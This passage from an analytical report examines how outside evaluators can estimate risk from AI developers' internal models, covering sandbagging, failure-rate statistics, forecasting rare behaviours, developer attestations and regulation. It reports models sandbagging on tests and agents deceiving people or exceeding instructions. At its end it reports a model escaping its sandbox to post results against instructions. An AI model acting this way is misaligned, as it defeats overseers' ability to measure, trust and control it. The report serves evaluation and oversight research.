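The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, in one case by 10 points on the science questions, so a higher score after training is weak evidence of sandbagging. An outsider estimating ability can accept this, because how well the model can do matters more to them than whether it was sandbagging. The 35-point gain was much larger than the 13 points the model had lost by sandbagging, so a score after training may be a cautious upper estimate.

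The effect of the training depended on the examples used. Training the model that underperformed on only one test worked poorly when the examples came from other tasks. Training the models not to refuse did not improve either sandbagger's performance, which suggests that testing a helpful-only version does not rule out sandbagging. An evaluator with only an API has less access than the team that got one model in five right, which had the weights and could examine the models' internal activity.

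The first team had trained these models to underperform, and both sandbaggers came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues could not calculate a general detection rate from so few models and only one team of evaluators. In an easier practice game, the evaluators caught one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. A model that decided for itself to underperform might be easier to catch if it wrote down its reasons, or harder if it resisted training.

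### Whether sandbagging happens in practice

Sceptics can point out that most examples of sandbagging come from models that researchers trained to do it, or from invented scenarios. METR's reviews of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max support the sceptics. METR also found in 2026 that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions when a task was hard, but usually to finish the task or appear to have finished it, and a model with that habit will try to score too high. The error from cheating in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation was far larger than any that evaluators have traced to sandbagging in a model on the market.

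One of the invented scenarios, though, is fairly close to real conditions. OpenAI told o3 that it was taking a test and that scoring above a certain level would block its deployment. The final model misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, up from 1.7% before safety training, although no researcher had trained it to underperform. Real dangerous-capability evaluations can create the same incentive, because developers publish policies under which a high score leads to restrictions, and a model may have read them. The model had much less reason to do badly on the engineering tests where awareness stayed at zero.

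For current models, sandbagging probably causes less error than cheating or a low token budget. No cases are known, but that is only modest evidence, since evaluators who cannot train a model are bad at finding them. The danger is greatest when a model scores surprisingly low on a test that could restrict its use, such as one on biological weapons, but does well on related subjects. An evaluator who sees that pattern can repeat the test with the stated consequences reversed, using only API access. However, a model whose score doesn't change could still be hiding its ability. Fine-tuning the model on a correct example is a stronger check, whether the evaluator or the developer runs it.

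## From capability to expected harm inside the company

Two configurations with the same ability can pose very different risks. In the running example, the chatbot and the company's coding agent may use the same checkpoint. A customer can ignore a faulty command written by the chatbot, but if the coding agent has permission to run commands on the computing cluster, the same mistake could delete a week of training results before anyone reads the command.

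### Permissions and scale

An agent that automates research needs the company's code, its training systems and enough computing power to run experiments. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models may also be able to reach model weights, safety tests and security controls. Access matters more for some harms than for others. Developing a weapon takes great ability but little access to the company's systems. Corrupting training data may take only permission to write to the right folder, so failing hacking exercises is little evidence that an agent couldn't do it. The damage could carry over into later models and be hard to detect.

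Delaney and colleagues leave out accidents, such as an agent writing broken code because a task is too hard for it. An estimate of total harm has to include them, because an agent with wide permissions can destroy valuable data by mistake.

A company may also run its agents far more often than any evaluator does. In September 2026, Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its main research platform. If each run lasted an hour and another then took its place, the platform would handle 720,000 runs a day. A failure that happens once in 100,000 runs would probably not appear in an evaluation of a few thousand runs, but it would happen about seven times a day on the platform.

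### Means, motive and opportunity

Delaney and colleagues divide the risk into means, motive and opportunity, a scheme they take from METR. Means are the ability to cause harm and to hide it. Motive is the inclination to cause harm. Opportunity is the chance to do it undetected, given the permissions, monitoring and other safeguards in place. Severe deliberate harm requires all three. They apply the scheme separately to misbehaving AI and to malicious insiders, and an outside test can inform some parts of it much better than others:

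| Source of harm | Factor | Main evidence | What an outside test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaving AI | Means | Tests of hacking, research skill and covert reasoning | A good deal, if the configuration is close to the internal one |
| Misbehaving AI | Motive | Behaviour when tempted, past misbehaviour, internal activity | Something, if the model behaves the same way in tests |
| Misbehaving AI | Opportunity | Permissions, monitoring, attacks on the safeguards | Almost nothing |
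| Malicious insider | Means | Help from the internal model beyond what public models give | A good deal, with a helpful-only version |
| Malicious insider | Motive | Staff vetting, security violations | Nothing |
| Malicious insider | Opportunity | Who can use, fine-tune or copy the model, and who checks | Nothing |

Evaluators can study a model's motives with a honeypot, a scenario in which the model appears to have an unmonitored chance to act against its developer. The model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the result.

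Even the evidence on means is incomplete without the developer's help. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic accidentally trained several models, including Mythos Preview, against their own chains of thought. Such training could teach a model to hide incriminating thoughts, and an outside evaluator would not know it had happened unless the company disclosed it.

For insiders, the relevant comparison is with public models. An internal model adds little to what a malicious employee could do if it helps a biologist no more than a public model does. This comparison doesn't cover sabotage, because a public model on a stranger's computer cannot change the company's training code. Delaney and colleagues also cite Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that it would need to invest more in security to defend against sophisticated insiders.

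The three factors depend on each other, so multiplying separate estimates of them can give the wrong answer. For example, a model that is better at hacking may find a weakness in the monitoring and so create its own opportunity. Like Clymer and colleagues, Delaney and colleagues expect arguments from inability to weaken first as models improve. This is a problem for outside evaluators, who can measure means better than the other two factors.

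### How much a clean test record rules out

Evaluators can also count how often a model misbehaves, for example by trying to get around a restriction. Suppose it never does so in n independent tests. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 1,000 clean tests, the upper bound is 0.3%. At that rate, 30,000 runs would produce 90 failures on average, so the evaluator cannot rule out that many.

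The true rate may be far lower, or zero. If it is 1 in 100,000, though, an evaluator who runs 1,000 tests has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, while the chance of at least one failure in 30,000 runs is about 26%.

Reducing this uncertainty through testing takes a very large number of runs. An evaluator would need 90,000 tests without a failure to lower the upper bound to an average of one failure in 30,000 runs. They would need about 1.75 million to show, with the same confidence, that the chance of any failure in 30,000 runs is below 5%.

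The tests must also be independent. An evaluator who runs 50 tasks 20 times each has 1,000 results. But if the model's behaviour depends almost entirely on the task, these results give little more information than 50 tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 6% instead of 0.3%. Failures inside the company may also cluster, because thousands of agents run the same model, often with similar instructions. Clustering doesn't change the average number of failures, but it raises the chance of a day with none and of a day with hundreds.

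### From failures to expected harm

Not every failure causes damage. A simple formula for the expected harm over a given period is:

expected harm = N × p × u × D

Here N is the number of runs, p is the chance that a run contains a harmful action or attempt, u is the share of these that get past the company's safeguards, and D is the average damage from each one that gets past. An outside test can help estimate p. N and u depend on how the company runs its agents, and D depends heavily on the agents' permissions.

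An outsider who knows nothing about the internal safeguards can set u to 1, which assumes they stop nothing and gives an upper limit on this part of the calculation. If the safeguards stop 99% of failures, the 90 failures in the example fall to about one. But a safeguard that catches 99% of careless mistakes may catch far fewer deliberate attempts to avoid it, so u needs a separate estimate for each kind of harm.

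For theft of the weights, the chance of at least one theft is more useful than the average, because the company can't get the weights back. If the runs are independent, this chance is 1 − (1 − pu)^N, with the same symbols as before.

### The same-distribution assumption

Applying a failure rate from tests to internal work assumes that both draw tasks from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of task, with the same surroundings and incentives to misbehave, is as common in the tests as it is at work. If this is wrong, the estimate can be off by much more than its statistical uncertainty.

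OpenAI's results for GPT-5.4 Thinking suggest how large the error can be. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model broke the harassment policy in 21% of its answers to prompts chosen because earlier models handled them badly. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.047% for prompts representative of recent ChatGPT use. The first rate is about 450 times the second. Small differences in grading might account for some of this gap, but most of it must come from the choice of prompts.

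Evaluators often choose difficult cases because they want to find failures, so the failure rate in such a test overstates the rate in everyday work. For example, OpenAI places a user's changes in a coding agent's way to test whether the agent overwrites them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding this. Treating the remaining 0.17 as a failure rate would predict about 5,100 incidents in 30,000 runs, but in most internal tasks a user's changes probably aren't in the agent's way.

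The opposite error is more dangerous. An agent tested on an empty practice machine never comes across a password to the computing cluster. Even a million runs there without misuse can't establish an upper limit on how often the agent would misuse a password it found while working inside the company.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

When tests and use match, evaluators can learn more from a clean record than the 3/n bound. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that accounts for how close each test came to a failure. A model might refuse a dangerous question 99 times out of 100 and answer it once. An evaluator who asks once will probably record a pass, but asking many times would let them estimate the 1% chance of failure, which the researchers call the query's elicitation probability.

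Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of queries will tend to contain worse ones. Jones and colleagues found a regular pattern in how the highest probability grows. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

score(n) = α + β × ln(n)

Here n is the number of queries, score(n) is the score that the worst of n queries should reach, and the test results determine α and β. The researchers extend the line to a larger n and convert the score back into a probability.

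Suppose the worst query in 100 has a 0.1% chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1% chance. Extending the line gives about 5% for the worst query in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. An evaluator could therefore predict that some query will produce dangerous answers fairly often without having seen one in an ordinary one-shot test.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each, made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000, and compared them with results from samples of up to 90,000. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more serious error because they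 make a model look safer than it is.

They also tested misaligned actions, which are closer to the concern about internal agents. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet different system prompts and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying its own weights. Their forecasts of the highest chance of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than the good one, the error was 14 points. Evaluators most need a forecast in these cases, because the test has shown no failure.

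A model's choice between two written options may not reliably predict what an agent does over several hours. Using the method on agents would also be expensive. Long runs in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests cost about $10 each, so repeating 1,000 tasks of that length 100 times would cost around $1 million. Jones and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by no longer repeating queries that are unlikely to be among the worst.

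The method still assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues drew both from the same source and varied only the number. They also studied attackers who don't adapt, whereas a malicious employee can learn from each refusal and try something new. And they checked forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times the size of the test, although they expect the method to work at larger scales.

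### Estimates from past traffic

A developer can build realistic tests from records of real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last reply from each and had a new model write a replacement. Automated graders counted how often the new replies showed each of 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying about using a tool, and these rates served as forecasts. After release, the researchers checked the forecasts by running the same graders on real conversations with the new model. In all, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

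OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. For example, GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast a rate of 1.7 in 100,000 for this behavior and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as high.

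For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were more accurate than using the previous model's rates as predictions for only 11 of the 20 behaviours, and they were no better on the main statistical test. But they were more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. Evaluators most need to predict these behaviours, because assuming that rates will stay the same can never reveal that a new model is worse.

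Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. Changes in what users asked contributed much less. OpenAI has since improved the simulation. According to the GPT-5.6 card, the median error was a factor of 1.2 when OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's traffic with GPT-5.5 itself. This tested the simulation, not a forecast for a new model. OpenAI had changed its method so much that it could not fairly check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

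OpenAI says its experiments could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. This limit is serious for agents, which may take hundreds of steps in a single run. If 30,000 runs contained 100 messages each, a behaviour with a rate of 1 in 200,000 messages would occur 15 times on average.

### Whether public traffic can stand in for internal work

The main ChatGPT study is weak evidence about internal agents. Williams and colleagues excluded employee conversations, API use and all traffic from the Codex coding agent. ChatGPT users usually don't give the model access to a company's training code, so it has few chances to damage that code. The study also replaced only one reply at a time, whereas an internal agent may act for hours on the results of its earlier actions.

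Outsiders usually can't get recent ChatGPT traffic either, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these with three newer models. The resulting forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, versus 50% for guessing. An outsider with API access could therefore get a rough idea of how a new chatbot will behave, but the researchers say agents would need separate validation.

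OpenAI has also tried the method on its internal work. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding tasks that employees had given to GPT-5.4 and replayed them with GPT-5.5. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could have caused the harm they wanted to predict, so another AI model imitated the tools' responses.

At first, a judge model asked to pick the real run from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. With these additions, the judge chose the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to chance. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, the rates of misaligned behaviour were also close to the real ones. GPT-5.5 did worse than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

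This is much better evidence about everyday internal work than any public dataset could provide. But the sample included only tasks for which OpenAI had a full copy of the code, and a judge model may miss differences that the tested model would detect. Replaying old tasks also can't show what a model will do with permissions that its predecessor never had. If the company lets its new coding agent start training runs for the first time, there are no past tasks of that kind to replay.

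In September 2026, OpenAI reported a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, the expected number of failures inside the company would fall by about half if staff gave the new model as many tasks as the old one, but would stay about the same if they gave it twice as many.

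OpenAI also published a score of 0.0% for Astra on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, did not find it encouraging that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to about zero between the two models. Even taken at face value, a score of zero only puts an upper limit on the rate of cheating under similar temptations, and that limit depends on the number of independent runs.

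## Developers' statements in place of inspection

An outside evaluator has to ask the company how many agents it runs, what they can access and who checks their work. A formal answer that the evaluator cannot check is an attestation. It allows the evaluator to draw a conditional conclusion instead of an unsupported one. For example, an evaluator who has tested only the chatbot has no grounds for saying that the coding agent is unlikely to corrupt the company's training code. If the company states that an engineer approves every change the agent makes, the evaluator can say that corruption is unlikely provided the statement is true.

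Readers can then judge the statement separately from the test, and they know which conclusion to withdraw if it proves false. Some conclusions depend on such statements much more than others. Let a be the chance that the statement is true, c the evaluator's confidence in the conclusion if it is true, and f the confidence if it is false:

confidence = a × c + (1 − a) × f

Suppose c is 95% and f is 60%. Someone who thinks the statement is 90% likely to be true should be 91.5% confident in the conclusion, and someone who thinks it is 50% likely should be 77.5% confident. If the model is so weak that f is 90%, the company's honesty hardly affects confidence in the conclusion, and the two figures are 94.5% and 92.5%.

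### METR's assurance checklist

METR introduced what it calls an assurance checklist for its evaluation of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's system card for that model lists three assumptions behind METR's conclusions, with examples of what OpenAI told METR in support of each. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, METR kept these three and added two, one about the model's opportunities for sabotage inside OpenAI and one about METR's own six-month projection. The table gives OpenAI's answers in shortened form, with the consequence if each were false:

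| Assumption | What OpenAI stated | Consequence if false |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not make the test misleading | It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | The scores are too low, and more training might restore the abilities |
| | It put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | A clean chain of thought is little evidence against sandbagging |
| No large jump in the ability to sandbag or sabotage | The measured abilities fit the growth in effective compute | The model may be stronger than its scores, or progress may have left the trend |
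| | It had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume | METR's reviewers may have missed signs of deception |
| METR's results match OpenAI's own evidence | It knew of nothing that directly contradicted the core results | OpenAI has evidence that could overturn the conclusion |
| | It knew of no technique or internal tool that drastically improves performance (GPT-5), or had shared any it knew of (GPT-5.1-Codex-Max) | Staff get much more out of the model than METR did |
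| No unexpectedly easy opportunities for sabotage (November only) | It did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | The model could tamper with the evidence about itself or its successors |
| | The model had no access to security-critical functions without some human oversight | A model with modest abilities could still do serious damage |
| The 20-hour ceiling is reasonable (November only) | Confidential information | OpenAI's next models could exceed the ceiling |

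METR sent OpenAI the November questions on 5 November and received answers to the most critical ones five days later. It did not verify any of the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

Several answers could be true even if the facts behind them were worrying. "Some human oversight" could mean that an engineer approves each command, or that somebody looks through a log once a week. A company could avoid direct pressure on a model's reasoning and still affect it indirectly, by rewarding only final answers that look innocent. A tool that doubled the time horizon might not count as a drastic improvement. The November answer about monitoring refers to GPT-5's reasoning, so read literally it does not cover the new model. METR had more detail than the summaries it published, so the full answers may have been more precise.

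METR could test a few of the answers indirectly. It examined 81 transcripts in which the reasoning was visible. An automated monitor flagged seven runs for possible sandbagging, and METR's staff judged all seven to be false alarms. The same monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples in earlier work. METR also ran the model in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, where it did worse than in METR's own, with an estimated time horizon of less than an hour. This makes it less likely that METR's choice of scaffold held the model back. It gives no information about tools OpenAI had not released, and no test could show what the model was allowed to do inside OpenAI.

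METR says OpenAI's answers to the GPT-5 checklist made it more confident that its measurements were not misleading. METR had used no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, and argued that GPT-5 could have faked its results undetected only after an unlikely jump in ability. OpenAI's answers were part of its reason for thinking there had been no such jump. OpenAI was well placed to know whether there had been one, but it also stood to gain from a reassuring answer.

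According to OpenAI's card, METR also observed that if it had found a serious risk, the best time to act would already have passed. Statements about an internal model are therefore most useful before staff start using it.

### Anthropic's assessments of its own models

Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before most staff could use the model. Delaney and colleagues note that the review included checks for sandbagging on dangerous-capability evaluations. A day is a short time to detect sandbagging. The evaluators in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging experiment misjudged four models out of five after 160 person-hours, though a developer can run many tests at once and can also train the model. Anthropic both ran the review and acted on the result, so outsiders have only Anthropic's account of how well the model did.

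Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the company's rewritten safety policy, assesses Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally and the safeguards around them. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". It gave the same rating, with the words "but not negligible", to sabotage by AI models and to help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. It rated the risk from help with novel chemical and biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

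The report focuses on Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable released model and the one its staff used most. They used it in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, sometimes with no human operator. OpenAI had told METR that it did not rely on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for critical safety work. Outsiders therefore can't assume that one developer's reassuring statement applies to another developer.

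Anthropic also says it would change its assessment and consider serious sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely carried out significant technical work with very little human oversight, though this would depend on the models' goals and on how well the company monitored them. An outsider can therefore ask how much of the agents' work a person checks and whether that share is falling.

### METR's review of the case on automated research

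In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the report's section on automated research. It agreed that Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field. But it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and said it would probably have disagreed if it had relied on that evidence alone.

Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of one of its entry-level researchers, and that the automation of AI research would be an early sign of automation in other fields. Most of Anthropic's automated tests had become too easy, so its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold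 and tools. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the result would have been the same whether all 16 employees put the chance at 40% or at 0.1%.

Five of the 16 participants at first gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic later told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. After follow-up, the accurate result was 15 answers below 50% and one missing answer. METR treated this as a significant problem in its original review, but removed the criticism from an updated version because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

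METR also thought the survey could have encouraged low answers. Anthropic told staff in the title and opening lines that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the company's next safety level, and in the table with the crucial question it asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see". It also followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. METR found no sign of strong pressure in summaries of the follow-up conversations, but it did not see the conversations themselves.

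More generally, METR doubted that employees can judge how much AI affects their work. In METR's trial, experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools made them faster. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated the model, and the survey would have exaggerated the risk. The trial is a good reason to distrust such surveys, but it does not show that this one understated the risk.

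The weakest step in the argument would have remained even with a better survey. METR was uncertain whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low. Progress could accelerate enormously even if people still chose the direction, with AI systems doing all the engineering, running the experiments and analysing the results. METR also wanted an explicit argument that automation would appear in AI research before other dangerous fields. It thought this was likely, but lacked the expertise in areas such as biology and cybersecurity to investigate it.

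METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence from outside the report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and the model had been on sale for months without credible reports that it was automating a dangerous field. A model used only inside the company has no such public record. Neither the report nor METR's review covers Mythos Preview, a stronger model that the company's staff had been using for more than ten weeks when METR published its review.

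METR had seen material that the public had not, including an internal review of the report, results from monitoring for faster research, and the survey questions. Anthropic made no redactions. It could have vetoed publication, but people would have noticed a veto because Anthropic had let METR say publicly that a review was under way. For an earlier review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) worked from an unredacted version, which included five passages hidden in the public one.

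A reviewer with this access can tell readers whether the hidden material matters. In its assessment of agents at four developers, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information from any of the companies was important to its conclusions. Readers still have to trust METR's statement, but METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer than the developers do.

### What the law requires

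Developers also have legal duties to report on internal use. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their safeguards before they release a model or use it "extensively internally". New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same text, as noted by both Kwon and Casper, and Delaney and colleagues. Both laws require a developer to describe its own plan and follow it, but neither sets a minimum standard for the safeguards.

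| Rule | Regular statement about internal use | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Confidential summary of risk assessments to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury may be imminent |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same, to a state office | 72 hours, or 24 hours in the same circumstances |
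| EU Code of Practice, for companies that signed it | Description of how the company has used the model and expects to use it | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |

The EU's wording is the most specific about how a model is used. Measure 7.1 of its code includes the model's role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models, so the company in the running example would have to say that its coding agent works on the code that trains the agent's successor.

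It is less clear when the company would have to say so. The description goes in a detailed report, which is due when a developer places a model on the market. Kwon and Casper write that for a model used only inside the company, the regulator mainly receives the company's general framework. The report is arguably also due for some internal models, because the EU's AI Act counts a system as in service when a company supplies it for its own use, and one of the Act's recitals treats a general-purpose model inside such a system as already on the market. Kwon and Casper thought this would cover most internal models in regular use, but in January 2026 they described key boundaries of the Act as untested.

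Illinois's SB 315 adds audits starting in 2028. An auditor able to inspect logs and permissions could check whether a developer's account is true, but one who saw only written policies would have to trust the developer much as the regulator does.

### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper found three gaps in how laws and proposals from 2025 treat internal use. All three remain in late 2026, though some rules narrow them.

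The first is unclear scope, because the California and New York laws explicitly mention internal use but neither defines "extensively". A company that had run its coding agent on a few projects for months could reasonably disagree with a regulator about whether the duty to review safeguards had begun.

Developers report at fixed points, but between them staff can retrain an internal model, connect it to other systems and widen its permissions without anything resembling a product launch. The EU code requires developers to update their reports after material changes, such as new tools or a larger inference budget, but the developer judges what is material. In California and New York, a quarterly summary may arrive too late. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it, so a developer could report on time every three months without mentioning such a model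 while it was purely internal.

The third gap, unequal information, is the hardest to close. An internal model may not generate the user reports, independent tests and press coverage that a public product does. New York requires developers to register, which identifies the companies to watch but not the models they run. Regulators in both states receive summaries without the underlying test data, and neither law gives them an independent way to verify those summaries. A federal bill introduced in September 2025 would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

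### A standard for reports on internal use

The laws let developers decide most of what goes into a report, so Delaney and colleagues propose a common standard for all three sets of rules. A developer would make separate safety cases for misbehaving AI and for malicious insiders, each covering means, motive and opportunity. The developer would focus on the added risk compared with models already available to the public.

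Developers would report every quarter to catch small changes that add up. A developer would also report within 14 days if a system were riskier than anything it had released and a change in means, motive or opportunity had undermined the previous safety case. Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview about a month before announcing it, assuming that the model counted as a significant increase in risk when staff first received it.

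The standard also calls for numbers that would be harder to distort than a survey of opinions. A developer could report the share of software tasks in its codebase that the model can complete, or how much computing goes to AI-designed experiments compared with human-designed ones. For surveys, Delaney and colleagues recommend attention to wording, the choice of respondents, and how long people spend on each question. Reports should present the strongest arguments against their conclusions and explain any missing evidence, because readers otherwise cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight.

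This standard does not clearly cover wider permissions. Delaney and colleagues count expanded access as part of internal use, but their examples of systems that need a report are more capable models, models with fewer safeguards and models trained in unusual ways. They also say that a single new tool does not by itself bring a system into scope. But a tool that lets the coding agent change training code could add more risk than a better checkpoint would.

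### How far outsiders can rely on such statements

The main objection to all of these documents is that the company chooses what to say and nobody outside can check it. Anthropic's next risk report, from August 2026, gives this objection some support. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) finds it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its main threats and complains that it concedes versions of his objections without changing its conclusions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

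To deter companies from lying, Kwon and Casper suggest fines tied to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems, but they acknowledge that somebody has to detect the lie first. Such penalties also do little about vague wording or honest mistakes. For example, Anthropic accidentally trained models on their chains of thought in at least two separate incidents, according to Delaney and colleagues. A company could make such a mistake and sincerely attest that it had not trained its models this way.

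Employees may know when a developer's statements are wrong. SB 53 requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous way to report concerns, with monthly updates on the investigation. Its protections apply to people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who works with the coding agent every day and sees that nobody reads its changes may not be covered. Kwon and Casper found no equivalent protections in New York's law.

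Companies also correct their own statements, sometimes to their disadvantage. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a disclosure in the August report that the filters meant to stop models helping with biological weapons did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from very low to low, and revealed an internal model that it had no plans to release.

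These admissions show that developers sometimes publish bad news about themselves. But the February report listed real-time filters among Anthropic's protections while the gap was open. An outsider testing the commercial product would have found working filters and had no reason to suspect a problem elsewhere. The August report corrected the February account about fifteen months after the gap opened, longer than many models remain a company's best.

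Outsiders can best check a developer's claims about a model's ability by comparing them with outside tests. If OpenAI had greatly understated what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could do, the false claim would have had to fit METR's measurements, other benchmark scores, the model's reasoning and, after release, customers' experience. Outsiders have no similar way to check claims about permissions or human review. They can therefore give a developer's statements about ability moderate weight when several independent results agree with them. They should give much less weight to general assurances about access and oversight, which matter most for an agent that already has the permissions to do harm.

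A developer can make those assurances more credible by making them easier to contradict. "Agents work under some human oversight" is nearly impossible to disprove, but if a developer states that an engineer approved every change agents made to the training code in October, except for 12 listed cases, a single employee with evidence of another unapproved change could disprove it.

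## Three 2026 cases in which the internal configuration became known

Outsiders seldom find out what a developer was running internally while they were testing its public models. In 2026 they found out at least part of this in three cases, one at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. The table shows how the five premises of the inference fared in each case:

| Premise | Claude Mythos Preview | OpenAI's long-horizon model | Hugging Face break-in |
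|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The tested model is as capable as the internal one | Failed | Failed | Failed for the model that did most of the damage |
| 2. The test draws out as much ability as internal use | Doubtful | Failed, even in OpenAI's own tests | Failed |
| 3. The score reflects the model's ability | No sign of failure | Unknown | Failed, as METR had warned |
| 4. A model below the threshold does only acceptable harm | Does not apply | Known harm was small | Failed |
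| 5. The developer's statements are accurate | Went out of date | Incomplete | Accurate but too narrow |

### Claude Mythos Preview

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was the best Anthropic model that most outsiders could test. It completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's simulated network attack. An evaluator with this result could reasonably have concluded that Anthropic's agents would get about halfway through such an attack. Anthropic's February risk report would have supported this conclusion, since it named Opus 4.6 as the model staff used most.

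But staff had been using Mythos Preview since 24 February. In the institute's tests, that model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65%. An average number of steps is also a different measure from a completion rate, but the difference matters for harm because an attacker who gets halfway through a network may gain nothing, while one who finishes controls it.

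Premise 1 therefore failed within weeks of the public model's release. An outsider who allowed for a lead would have estimated the internal model's capability more accurately, at least on software tasks. METR put the time horizon of Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. With a lead time of 60 days and a doubling time of 89 days, the formula from the section on lead time gives about 19 hours for Anthropic's best internal model, which is consistent with METR's estimate of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. No similar formula converts 16 steps out of 32 into a chance of completing the attack.

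Premise 2 is doubtful because the model's performance was still improving at the institute's token limit, so staff with a larger token budget might have got better results. Premise 4 does not apply, since nobody argued that the model was too weak to be dangerous. Delaney and colleagues report that Anthropic did not plan to make the model generally available, so outside testers could not rely on a general release to gain access.

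Before Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, an outsider with accurate test results and an accurate account of Opus 4.6 could still have been estimating the risk of the wrong model.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Outsiders therefore knew that the company had an unreleased model with exceptional mathematical ability, but not how it behaved. On 20 July, OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had given staff limited access to the model and then paused its use after failures that its evaluations had missed.

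One failure involved the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. While working on this task, the model found a better training method. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service, but the contest's instructions are to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's instructions, and to do so it spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, the isolated computer environment it was running in.

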